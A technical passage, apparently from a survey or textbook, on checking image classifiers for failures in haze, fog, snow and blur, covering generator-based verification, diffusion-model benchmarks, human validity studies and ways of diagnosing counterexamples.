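The generator is still a bottleneck, because the verifier has to reason through both the generator and the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured this on a small network that labels faces as male or female. They placed each of three decoders in front of the network and checked whether the label stays the same as the head's pose changes. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, and lower is better.

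| Decoder | FID | Proved, of 100 | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deep | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet18 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 |

The decoder that produced the most realistic pictures allowed no proofs. The number of failures also changes with the decoder, although every row uses the same classifier.

Hanspal and Lomuscio's alternative leaves the decoder out of the proof. They split the classifier at an intermediate layer and train an invertible layer that converts the features at that point into hidden variables. The verifier starts from a set of hidden variables, runs the invertible layer backwards to recover the features, and passes them through the rest of the classifier. On the same face network, this gave 88 to 99 proofs per 100 queries, depending on where they split the classifier, and a proof took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds on average. The method also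 worked on ResNet18 classifiers for traffic signs.

The two methods check different sets, so the second method's higher number of proofs does not show that the classifier is safer than the first method suggested. The classifier's early layers help define the set that the second method checks. If those layers confuse a snowy sign with something else, the sign's features may lie outside the set, in which case the proof does not cover that sign.

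A counterexample from this method is a list of hidden variables, which a decoder must turn into a picture before an engineer can use it. The decoded pictures fooled the full classifier in 85 per cent of cases for traffic signs but only 34 per cent for faces. A short local search from the same starting point raised these figures to 92 and 100 per cent. The experiments cover pose and features such as glasses, but not weather.

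### What a proof over generated pictures covers

Any proof of this kind covers only the pictures that the generator can make. If the generator produces a smear that no snowfall would leave, the verifier may report a failure that will never happen on the road. The verifier may also report a proof for a classifier that fails in some kind of real snow, if the generator can't produce that kind of snow. In the extreme case, the generator makes the same picture whatever the values of its hidden variables, and any classifier that gets this picture right passes. Hanspal and Lomuscio list this among the weaknesses of placing a generator in front of the classifier.

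Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that an engineer can look at each counterexample and see which network is at fault. If the picture shows a plausible foggy sign, the classifier needs improvement. If it doesn't, the generator probably needs more training data of that kind.

This reply works for unrealistic pictures but not for missing ones, because a successful proof gives the engineer no picture to inspect. For missing pictures, Wu and colleagues say only that the generator still represents a large class of pictures on which the classifier is right. They also want people to check the generator's output, which they compare to industry verification teams continually revising their specifications with product teams.

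Wong and Kolter offer a mathematical answer. Suppose the decoder rebuilds a real altered picture with an average squared error of e over the hidden variables that the encoder proposes. Their first theorem says that some point in a large enough ball produces a picture whose squared distance from the real one is at most

e/(1 − α)

Here 1 − α is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies within radius r. A ball of radius r is enough in the ideal case, where the encoder's values match the prior network's predictions, but the ball has to be larger if they differ.

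Even in the ideal case, the theorem guarantees little about the sets that Wu and colleagues verified. With eight hidden variables, a ball that holds half of the distribution has a radius of 2.7. Their largest radius in the table is 0.5, and a Euclidean ball of that radius holds only about one part in 100,000 of the distribution. The bound on the squared error is then about 100,000 times e, which is too large to be useful. The proofs still hold for the pictures in the ball, but the theorem does not show that real fog is among or near them.

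A small error may also be enough to change the classifier's output. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment, the average error of the closest picture they found in the set was 0.005. If this is the mean squared error on values from 0 to 1, the L2 distance between the real picture and the generated one is √(3,072 × 0.005), or about 3.9. That is more than twice the 1.74 that the usual limit on adversarial changes allows, so a classifier can easily be right on the generated picture and wrong on the real one. To cover the real pictures, a proof would have to include an L2 ball of that radius around every generated picture, which is harder than the adversarial problem.

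The bound also applies only to alterations for which the error is known to be small. Measurements on pairs photographed in light snow cannot bound the error in a blizzard.

The wildfire detector's blur network is easier to check because the team can compare it with the manufacturer's simulation at any setting. On settings kept out of training, its error was below the sensor's noise. Other settings remain untested, and the team plans to verify the network in future work. With only four inputs, they could test a fine grid and bound how much the network's and the simulation's patches can differ between grid points, much as Batten and colleagues did for rotated pictures. Adding that error as a small free term to each of the 25 pixel values would extend the proof to the simulation, but it would also add 25 unknowns to queries that already tend to time out.

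An engineer who has a usable formula should therefore prefer it to a generator. Hanspal and Lomuscio likewise recommend hidden-variable sets mainly for changes that are hard to define mathematically.

### Weather from diffusion models

Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise from a random pattern over many steps. They can draw convincing snow and rain, but each picture takes many runs of a very large network, so proofs are not yet feasible. Recent work uses them for testing instead. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), for example, uses a separate diffusion model for each of three tasks: everyday objects, faces and road scenes.

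Earlier tests with diffusion models usually compared a picture "in snow" with one without, and the object often changed shape between the two. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) vary the strength of the weather continuously. For each class of object and kind of weather, they train a small set of extra weights, multiply them by a strength s, and add the result to the diffusion model's weights. At s = 0 the picture has no added snow, and larger values add more. They leave the extra weights out of the first quarter of the generation steps, which largely determine the layout, so the object keeps its shape. A classifier's failure point is the smallest s at which it errs, and corresponds to DeepCert's failure threshold.

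The benchmark has 192,168 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. Six of its 14 changes are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms, and the rest are styles such as cartoons. Across more than 40 classifiers, failures in snow generally increased gradually as s rose. In cartoon style, many classifiers failed abruptly at about s = 1.5, perhaps because they labelled the picture a comic book.

At high strengths, the model sometimes generates something other than the intended object. To remove such pictures, Dünkel and colleagues compare each picture with a description of its class and with its unaltered version, using two networks that had not been trained on ImageNet. On a hand-labelled collection, this filter removed 88 per cent of the invalid pictures and 12 per cent of the valid ones. A simpler filter removed 90 per cent of the invalid pictures but also 36 per cent of the valid ones. Many of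 those valid pictures were difficult to classify, so removing them makes classifiers look better than they are. In a user study, 1 per cent of the pictures that passed the first filter did not show the intended class.

An invalid share of 1 per cent is low for a benchmark but can be high for a collection of counterexamples. If a classifier fails on 10 per cent of all pictures and on nearly all the invalid ones, about one in ten of its apparent failures is invalid. The share of valid pictures among those the classifier gets wrong is therefore more useful than the share among all pictures. *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines a diffusion model with a large language model, reports that people found only one picture in a random sample of 300 that had lost its original label. In a separate sample of 100 pictures that a ResNet18 had misclassified, people could still classify most correctly.

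A valid picture may still differ from real weather in ways that matter to the classifier. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and tested it on real and generated bad weather. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95 per cent up to a strength of 1.5 and started to fall at 2.0, with fog reducing it most. Its accuracy on the real bad-weather photographs was lower than on the generated pictures, even those at the highest strength of 3.0. They attribute the gap largely to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size, but the comparison cannot rule out that real weather is also harder to classify than the generated kind.

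When a classifier mislabels a generated picture, the weather isn't always the cause. Diffusion models learn from captioned photographs in which snow tends to appear with other things. If most snowy pictures of dogs show huskies, asking for more snow may also change the breed. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't remove all such side effects.

The opposite problem, a change too slight to register, occurred in driving scenes. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes a system that turns clear scenes into rainy or snowy ones. In the internal representations of a general object detector, differences between scenes obscured the effect of the weather, so the researchers used a network trained to recognise weather to evaluate the generated pictures.

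Diffusion models could also help with proofs by supplying the pairs of clear and snowy pictures that a small, verifiable generator needs for training. Wu and colleagues warn that photographing the same scenes under new conditions may be costly, and generated pairs would avoid that. But the small generator would inherit the diffusion model's mistakes and add its own.

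## Checking that a counterexample matters

A search for haze or blur failures can return hundreds of misclassified pictures, and some of them give no reason to change the classifier. An engineer can sort them by asking four questions about each one:

1. Does the classifier still get the picture wrong once it is stored as an ordinary image file?
2. Can people still recognise the original class?
3. Does the strength of the haze or blur lie within the operating conditions?
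4. Is the artificial picture close enough to the real condition that the classifier would fail there too?

### Running the classifier on the stored picture

The engineer should round the picture to 8 bits, save it in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it and run the complete system on it. JPEG is unsuitable because its compression alters the picture further. The run should use the same network, resizing and numerical precision as the system that will go into service.

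Rounding matters only when the margin is close to zero. In the earlier toy classifier, the margin is a weighted sum of 3,072 values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Rounding changes each value by up to 1/510, but the effects mostly cancel, so the margin typically shifts by about 0.0006. A counterexample with a margin of −0.0001 may therefore be classified correctly once it is stored in a file, while one with a margin of −0.01 will almost certainly still be misclassified.

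If the classifier labels the stored picture correctly, the engineer should try slightly higher levels of the haze or other condition. Raising white haze by 0.005, for example, brightens a black pixel by a little over one 8-bit level. If the classifier mislabels one of the new pictures, that picture becomes the counterexample. Otherwise, the failure probably exists only in unrounded arithmetic or in a verifier's simplified model, and is unlikely to occur in a system that receives 8-bit pictures.

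### Whether any answer could be right

At ε = 1, every sign image is the same plain rectangle of haze colour, so no label is right for it. DeepCert's networks 3A and 3B classify this rectangle as a 50 km/h sign. Since 750 of the 4,110 test signs are 50 km/h signs, both networks have 18 per cent accuracy on images that show no sign.

In an 8-bit file, the sign vanishes slightly before ε = 1. A nine-step halving search can test levels up to 511/512, where white haze leaves black only half a brightness level below white, and rounding removes that difference. People lose sight of the sign much earlier, since at ε = 0.97 fewer than 8 of the 256 levels separate black from white. A misclassification at such a level shows that the classifier violates the written requirement, but the requirement is at fault because it covers pictures that nobody can read.

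*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls a picture valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the classifier's classes. A valid picture may no longer match its original label. For example, if blur closes the gaps in the 3 on a 30 km/h sign, people see an 80, and a classifier that answers 80 agrees with them.

To check a picture, the engineer can show the stored file to several people who have not seen the clear version. Each person chooses a class from the list or answers "none of these" or "unsure". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* also records the share of "unsure" answers, because a high share suggests that the pictures no longer belong to the task. Mixing in a few clear pictures will expose careless viewers. With seven speed limits to choose from, two people who guess will both be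 right once in 49 times, and five people will all be right once in about 16,800.

If most people can't name the class shown in a picture, the picture should not count as a misclassification. It may still show that the system lacks a needed function, because a system that can't read a sign should report that instead of guessing.

### Where people begin to err

Showing every picture to five people is slow, so in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured in advance how much a picture can be altered before people begin to make more mistakes. They require a classifier to be as accurate on altered pictures as on clear ones up to that point.

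They don't measure that point by the strength in a formula, because the same brightening can reveal a car in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. Instead they use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The visual change is

Δv = 1 − VIF

The score runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a total loss. Hu and colleagues set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

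Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge altered photographs from ImageNet. For each of eight kinds of change, five people judged each of 1,000 photographs. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the viewer answered "car" or "not car". Hu and colleagues then looked for the amount of visual change at which viewers' accuracy falls significantly below its level on clear pictures, and the amount at which viewers start to change their answers.

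| Change | Δv at which accuracy falls | Δv at which answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifts in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still spot a car when blur had removed nearly all the measured information. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the accuracy limits were lower, at 0.63 for contrast and 0.61 for frost.

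None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but many missed narrowly. ResNet50, a standard network, correctly classified 99.2 per cent of pictures within the blur limit and 99.6 per cent of clear ones. The largest drop in accuracy was 8 percentage points, for a CIFAR-10 network when the contrast was changed.

An engineer can't apply these limits directly to speed-limit signs, because spotting a car is easier than telling 30 from 80, and Hu and colleagues warn that their limits hold only for pictures like those in the experiment. They did not test haze, but VIF should suit it because uniform haze weakens all differences between pixels by the same factor, which is the kind of loss VIF is designed to measure. The limits are also averages over many pictures, so a counterexample below the limit may still be unreadable.

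*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 16 classes and 14 kinds of change, six of them blurs. The researchers collected about 70,000 answers on altered pictures from 7,718 participants. No network matched people over the whole range from a clear picture to a ruined one. The researchers also found groups of changes, such as different types of noise, that affect people in much the same way but networks differently. An engineer could measure human limits once for such a group, but would have to test the classifier on each change in it.

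More recent networks have caught up with people on at least some tasks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people classify distorted photographs in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to view each photograph. The best networks matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. The distortions were deliberately artificial, such as mosaics and stickers, because the web pictures used to train networks already include plenty of blur and noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about haze, but it shows that a picture can hold more information than people use. Training one network on the distortions raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45 to 81 per cent.

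An engineer can reasonably require a classifier to recognize images at least as well as people do, though it may be able to do better. If people can't read a hazy sign, the engineer can excuse the classifier's mistake, even though a better classifier might get it right.

### How often generated tests lose their label

This check matters most for pictures from automatic test generators. Riccio and Tonella ran five tools that alter or create pictures until a classifier errs, and had 220 people judge the results, with two people judging each picture. They excluded pictures if the two judges disagreed about validity. The table compares DeepXplore, which changes the lighting or covers parts of the picture, with Sinvad, which adjusts the hidden variables of an image generator.

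| Pictures | DeepXplore: valid (%) | DeepXplore: valid pictures that kept their class (%) | Sinvad: valid (%) | Sinvad: valid pictures that kept their class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81 | 92 | 100 | 58 |
| House numbers | 77 | 79 | 90 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 90 | 94 | 60 | 83 |

Sinvad made convincing house numbers, but most showed a different digit from the one it started with, so the classifier's "error" may well have been the right answer in those cases. The ImageNet figures are rough because they come from only 20 pictures per tool.

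Newer generators have the same problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tested three types of generator with 364 assessors. The next table gives its results for a diffusion model, using the larger of two search steps.

| Pictures | Misclassified | Confirmed as valid with the original class |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 12 |
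| House numbers | 95 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 63 |

The confirmed counts are somewhat low because Maryam and colleagues could not confirm a picture when the assessors disagreed about it. Even so, counting every misclassified house number as a failure would have given 95 failures, while people confirmed only four.

Altering a picture can also remove one labelled object while leaving the rest of the scene intact. In driving pictures altered by *DILLEMA*, assessors found that the road was still visible in 99 per cent of cases, but the pedestrian in only 11 of 13. A driving system that detects no pedestrian in the other two pictures is correct, so those pictures are not counterexamples for pedestrian detection.

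These rates matter more for learned weather than for uniform haze, which can't redraw a digit.

Software can do some of the checking, but it may reject valid hazy pictures. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators, which flag pictures unlike the training data. The validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, but one, SelfOracle, rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people had accepted. Riccio and Tonella attribute such rejections to backgrounds that were no longer fully black. White haze also lightens a digit's background, so SelfOracle would probably reject many hazy digits that people can read.

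### Other classifiers in place of people

A group of classifiers can also stand in for human judges. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used such a group to judge counterexamples that the verifier α,β-CROWN found in small L∞ boxes around handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's answer. One of their examples is a 0 that looks enough like a 6 for either answer to be reasonable.

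Afzal and colleagues replaced the expert with an ensemble of other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. The ensemble accepts every label that at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, give to the altered picture. They then checked the ensemble's results by hand for one network of each kind.

| | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from the verifier | 695 | 615 |
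| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| Genuine failures among those | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives according to the hand check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports a hand-checked rate of 12.86 per cent for digits, but its own counts give 11.4 per cent. By those counts, the ensemble caught only 35 of the 79 false positives for digits and 8 of the 35 for CIFAR-10.

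Afzal and colleagues also used the ensemble before the search. They collected the labels it accepts for the clear picture and restricted the verifier to searching for labels outside that list. On the digit network, this cut the share of false positives, as checked by hand, to 3.2 per cent and raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307. The method could be dangerous for road signs, because if the ensemble accepts both 30 and 80 for a slightly unclear sign, the verifier no longer searches for confusion between the two, which is one of the worst possible errors.

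A more basic weakness is that the ensemble may share the fault under investigation, because its members learned from the same kind of pictures as the network they check. If three of nine sign classifiers also classify a hazy 70 as a 50, the ensemble accepts 50 and dismisses a real failure. The ensemble wrongly dismissed 13 digits and four CIFAR-10 pictures, so such mistakes do happen, but the counts don't show whether a shared fault caused them. DeepCert's networks 3A and 3B are a clearer example. Both classify a blank rectangle as a 50 km/h sign, so an ensemble of the two would accept that label unanimously.

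It is therefore safer to use an ensemble to decide which counterexamples people look at first, and to let only people discard one.

### Whether the level occurs in use

The engineer converts the counterexample's haze level into a visibility, or its blur into a speed and exposure time, and compares the result with the written limits of the operating conditions. This takes seconds, so it can come before any human check. The conversion must use the distance at which the system has to read the sign.

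A counterexample outside the limits is worth keeping as a record of the safety margin, even though it does not violate the requirement. That margin may be smaller than the errors in a simple haze formula.

The limits should also cover combinations of conditions. Haze and motion blur may each be acceptable on their own, but the engineer still has to decide whether the system must handle both together, for example on a fast road in fog.

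Paterson and colleagues make this comparison easier for domain experts by showing them one sign from each class with the average amount of haze that makes network 3A fail. The experts can then judge by eye whether such haze is normal at the site. But a picture of the average failure level would not show that network 3B, for example, misclassifies several 70 km/h signs in light haze. The experts should therefore also see the sign that fails at the lowest level.

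### Whether the picture looks like real weather

A simple check on appearance compares the statistics of artificial images with those of real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that count people in crowds, does this for rain and snow. For each, it uses two measurements that separate real photographs taken in that weather from clear ones. At every strength, the artificial images have to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real rain or snow photographs. An engineer could do the same for haze with contrast and colour saturation, using photographs from the site where the classifier will be used.

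The likely faults in an artificial weather image depend on the weather being simulated. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) sorted the images that failed its checks by cause. For fog, 88 per cent of 426 failures looked unrealistic but kept the content of the scene, 10 per cent changed the content without looking unrealistic, and none did both. For snow, 28 per cent of 834 failures involved changed content. A reviewer of artificial fog should therefore look mainly for fog that looks unrealistic, while a reviewer of artificial snow also has to compare the objects in the scene before and after the snow was added.

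If the picture fails this check, the engineer should correct the formula and repeat the search before attributing the error to the classifier. But passing the check proves little about the classifier. *CrowdCC* notes that matching statistics don't show whether a comparison of networks would give the same result in natural weather.

### Whether artificial fog predicts real failures

The strongest objection to this approach is that a classifier may fail on artificial haze but work on real haze, or the reverse. This concern became prominent in 2020, when Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet networks and found that robustness to artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to natural differences between photo collections. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in 2021 that some gains on artificial benchmarks do carry over to real pictures. Most of the natural differences in that debate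 did not involve weather, so neither side settled the question for fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They used real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog, and then clear street scenes with 15 artificial effects, each at the middle of five strengths. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the artificial scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 that they don't predict them at all.

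| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial effects are a reliable proxy for comparing networks overall. This holds on average but not for fog, where the correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores in real fog. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice over the scene, was a better predictor.

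The artificial snow predicted real results best, although it looks different from real snow to a person. An engineer therefore can't tell from how realistic an artificial condition looks whether it predicts failures, and has to test that on the classifier.

The poor result for fog may not apply fully to cropped signs, because the benchmark's fog effect is a random cloudy pattern that ignores distance. The correlations describe how networks compare with each other, not whether a given network fails at the same visibility in both kinds of fog.

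Two studies of training also suggest that networks learn peculiarities of artificial fog. In *From Filters to VLMs* (2025), a fog-removal network worked well on artificial fog, but on real fog it lowered an object detector's score from 37.3 to 35.6 per cent. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on artificial fog and then on real fog. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse than ones trained only on real fog. Raising the learning rate tenfold in the second stage, which lets new examples change the network faster, turned this loss into a gain of up to 1.2 percentage points.

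None of these studies adds artificial fog to a clear photograph and compares the result with a photograph of the same scene in real fog. An engineer with a fixed camera can make this comparison. Suppose the classifier fails on 20 signs when artificial fog reduces visibility to about 400 m. The engineer photographs the same signs when real fog reaches that density and runs the classifier on the new photographs. If it fails on all 20, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of such counterexamples also occur in real fog. If it fails on ten, the share could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The engineer should also photograph signs that passed the artificial test, since only those can reveal failures that artificial fog misses.

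Until someone has done such a test, a haze counterexample is good evidence of where to look for failures, but it can't reliably show how often the classifier will fail on the road.

### Five invented counterexamples

The following invented cases show how the checks work together. In them, a system must read speed-limit signs 50 m away in daytime fog with visibility as low as 300 m, which is a haze level of 0.39. A search has returned five counterexamples, and five people have looked at each stored picture.

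| Case (invented) | Sign and wrong answer | Haze | What the checks find | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 read as 80 | 0.22, white | The classifier reads the stored file correctly, and also the files at 0.225 and 0.23 | Not a failure in use; note the small margin |
| B | 50 read as 30 | 0.97, white | The stored file fails, but four of the five people are unsure | Remove from the error count; test whether the system can report an unreadable sign |
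| C | 100 read as 120 | 0.63, white | All five people read the sign, but the visibility is about 150 m | Outside the limits; keep as a record of the safety margin |
| D | 60 read as 80 | 0.30, green | All five people read the sign and the level is allowed, but fog at the site is grey | Correct the haze colour and search again |
| E | 30 read as 80 | 0.31, white | All five people read the sign, the visibility is about 400 m, and the classifier fails on eight of ten photographs in real fog | Genuine failure; repair before release |

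The result for case C depends on the distance in the requirement. If the system also had to read signs 100 m away, a visibility of 300 m would produce the same haze level of 0.63, and the picture would count as a failure within the limits.

In case D, the engineer repeats the search with grey haze and finds no error up to 0.39. The green picture still shows that the classifier is sensitive to colour, which could matter under coloured street lighting, but it is not evidence of a problem in fog.

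Case E is the first to repair because real photographs confirm it and because a car that misreads a 30 limit as 80 may speed up in fog. The opposite error would make the car slow down unnecessarily.

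## Using counterexamples to diagnose and improve a classifier

An engineer can learn little about a network from one traffic sign that it misclassifies in haze. It is more useful to measure the failure threshold of every picture in a test set, which is the haze level at which a network first misclassifies it. The engineer can then compare networks, find the classes that fail in light haze, and look for what those failures have in common.

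### Reading the thresholds together

Contextual Robustness, the software that accompanies DeepCert, saves one threshold per picture. It plots accuracy against ε for each network and each class, and draws box plots of the thresholds.

The accuracy at level ε is the share of pictures whose threshold is above ε. If five pictures have thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, the accuracy is 80 per cent on clear pictures, 60 per cent at ε = 0.3 and 40 per cent at ε = 0.5. A curve drawn this way never rises, so it doesn't show when the network gets a picture right again in thicker haze.

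An average threshold can mislead, so the engineer should read the curve at the level the system has to withstand. Suppose one network tolerates haze of 0.5 on each of four signs, while another tolerates 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Both average 0.5, but if the system must work up to 0.39, the first network passes on all four signs and the second fails on one.

Averaging over different versions of a condition causes the same problem. In the camera-shake proofs, the digit networks failed on 20 per cent of pictures with vertical shake and 71 per cent with shake at 135°. The average over the four directions was 49 per cent. A reader given only that average would not see how much the direction matters, and could miss the cheap remedy of changing the camera mount so that it vibrates in a less harmful direction.

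### Choosing between the traffic-sign networks

Paterson and colleagues trained six networks on speed-limit signs, two of each design. The table describes the four more accurate ones.

| Network | Design | Accuracy on clear signs | As the condition gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Large, ReLU only | 0.868 | Loses accuracy quickly in haze; others overtake it even in light haze |
| 2B | Large, ReLU only | 0.866 | Fairly robust to haze, poor under contrast changes |
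| 3A | Convolutional | 0.988 | Ahead of 3B in haze up to about 0.7 |
| 3B | Convolutional | 0.984 | Ahead of 3A in haze beyond about 0.7, and under contrast changes |

On clear pictures, 2A correctly classifies about eight more of the 4,110 test signs than 2B does, and 3A about 16 more than 3B. These leads are too small to decide which network to use if the system will often operate in haze. 2A performs worse than 2B in any noticeable haze.

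The crossing point between 3A and 3B matters only if the system has to work in haze that thick. A haze level of 0.7 means a visibility of about 125 m for a sign 50 m away, and about 250 m for a sign 100 m away. If the system only has to work when visibility is 300 m or more, 3A is the better choice at both distances.

Haze weakens the contrast in a picture and the contrast formula strengthens it, which makes Network 2B's results less surprising. An engineer who expects both fog and low sun therefore needs both curves. Paterson and colleagues conclude that a single network is unlikely to be the best choice in every condition.

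These results cover only six networks, two per design, which is too few to show that one design handles haze better than another. Retraining 3A from a different random start could also move the crossing point.

On CIFAR-10, the two convolutional networks classify 84 and 85 per cent of clear pictures correctly, and the four simpler ones 47 to 53 per cent. The convolutional networks remain much more accurate under most conditions, but become less accurate than the simpler ones once blur exceeds 0.7. If the published results used the released code, a blur of 0.7 is a Gaussian blur with a σ of about 1.4 pixels.

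The convolutional networks may depend on fine edges that blur removes, while the simpler ones use broad patches of colour that survive it. The convolutional networks may instead give most blurred pictures the same one or two labels. The accuracy curves don't show which explanation is right, but a tally of the wrong labels at ε = 0.8 would help. The crossing of the curves is a poor reason to choose a simple network, because the simple networks misclassify about half of the clear pictures. It would be wiser to avoid using the system in such blur or to train a better network.

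### Classes, outliers and wrong answers

Curves for single classes show differences that the overall curve does not. 3B withstands more haze than 3A on 30 km/h signs but less on 70 km/h signs.

The 50 km/h signs seem almost immune to haze on both networks because both label a blank rectangle as 50. An engineer can detect this by also measuring how often each answer is right. Suppose that in heavy haze a network labels all 750 of the 50 km/h signs correctly, but also labels half of the other 3,360 signs as 50. Its accuracy on 50 km/h signs is then 100 per cent, but only 31 per cent of its "50" answers are right. The engineer can also repeat the test with grey or black haze. If the network gives the new blank rectangle a different label and starts to misclassify the 50 km/h signs, they seemed immune only because it labelled the original blank rectangle as 50.

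The box plots show outliers, which are pictures with unusually low thresholds for their class. Classifier 3B misclassifies several pictures of 70 km/h signs in light haze, but 3A does not. Since 3A still classifies them correctly, the pictures must contain enough information, so the weakness is in 3B. Paterson and colleagues suggest that an engineer look for features these pictures share, then retrain with more pictures of that kind or add a safeguard for use on the road.

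It helps to check the margins on the clear pictures before looking for such features. If an outlier had a small margin without haze, almost any disturbance could cause a misclassification, and more training pictures of such signs may be enough. A large margin on the clear picture combined with a low haze threshold suggests a problem with haze itself.

An engineer can also use the wrong labels to distinguish failures with different causes. The CIFAR-10 truck that is misclassified in two separate bands of haze is labeled an automobile in the lower band and a bird in the upper one. Confusing two similar vehicles is a different error from mistaking a vehicle for a bird, so the engineer should record the wrong label for each band.

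A threshold shows the level at which a failure begins, but not its cause. The classifier might misclassify a sign at 0.2 because the sign is small in the picture, stands in shade, or has a branch across one digit. To choose between these explanations, the engineer needs more information about each picture.

### Tables of failure attributes

One way to organise that information is a table with a row for each failure and a column for each attribute. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) calls this an error table. The researchers tested squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road pictures, on artificial scenes assembled from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. Their generator also varied the number and position of the cars and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the generator had built each scene, it could fill in most of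 the table automatically.

For attributes with no natural order, such as the car model, they counted how often each combination occurred. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded from this that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

That conclusion is too strong, because such scenes make up only 13 of the 500 failures, or 2.6 per cent. If they also make up 2.6 per cent of all the pictures the generator produces, they fail no more often than others. To check this, the engineer should record the pictures that pass as well as those that fail.

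For ordered attributes such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most. They first explain that a large coefficient in this direction means the attribute hardly matters, since the network fails whatever the attribute's value. But they then interpret large coefficients for the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44) as evidence that the network is sensitive to these attributes. Neither interpretation is reliable without comparing the failures with the pictures the network got right.

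The table helped find more failures. Limiting the search to the kinds of scene identified in the table produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random scenes.

In an invented example, an engineer makes such a table for 200 signs, 30 of which fail below the required haze level. Of the 60 signs in shade, 18 fail (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the 140 in the light (9 per cent). Shade looks like a cause, but shaded signs may also tend to have trees behind them. To test the effect of shade, the engineer can brighten the clear pictures of the 18 shaded signs that failed, add the haze again and repeat the search. If most of them now pass, darkness probably contributed to the failures. If they still fail, the engineer can replace the trees with a plain background and try again.

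### Groups of similar failures

Filling in a table by hand takes a long time, and it can contain only attributes that somebody thought of. Clustering sorts the failing pictures into groups of similar ones without such a list. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of doing this. The best worked as follows:

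1. Run each failing picture through a network already trained on everyday photographs, and keep its internal features as a list of numbers.
2. Reduce each list to a few numbers with UMAP, a method that keeps similar pictures close together.
3. Group the pictures that lie in the same dense region, using the clustering method DBSCAN.

An engineer then looks at a few pictures from each group and names what they share. In one example, a network that monitors car seats fails on child seats with a bag in them. The engineer could retrain the network with more such pictures or, if that is not enough, add a radar sensor.

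To measure how well the groups match real causes, they chose pictures that six networks handled correctly and added a known fault that made the network fail, such as blur, noise, darkness or a hand over the driver's face. With the best methods, an average of 94.3 per cent of the pictures in a group had the same fault, and the groups covered 96.7 per cent of the faults. The methods still worked when a fault caused less than 10 per cent of the failures.

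These faults were easy to see, because the blur had a radius of 30 pixels and the dark pictures kept only 30 per cent of their brightness. After a haze search, the engineer already knows that haze is present and wants to know why some signs fail sooner than others. Clustering the hazy pictures might just sort them by the amount of haze. Clustering the clear originals of the signs that fail early would probably be more useful.

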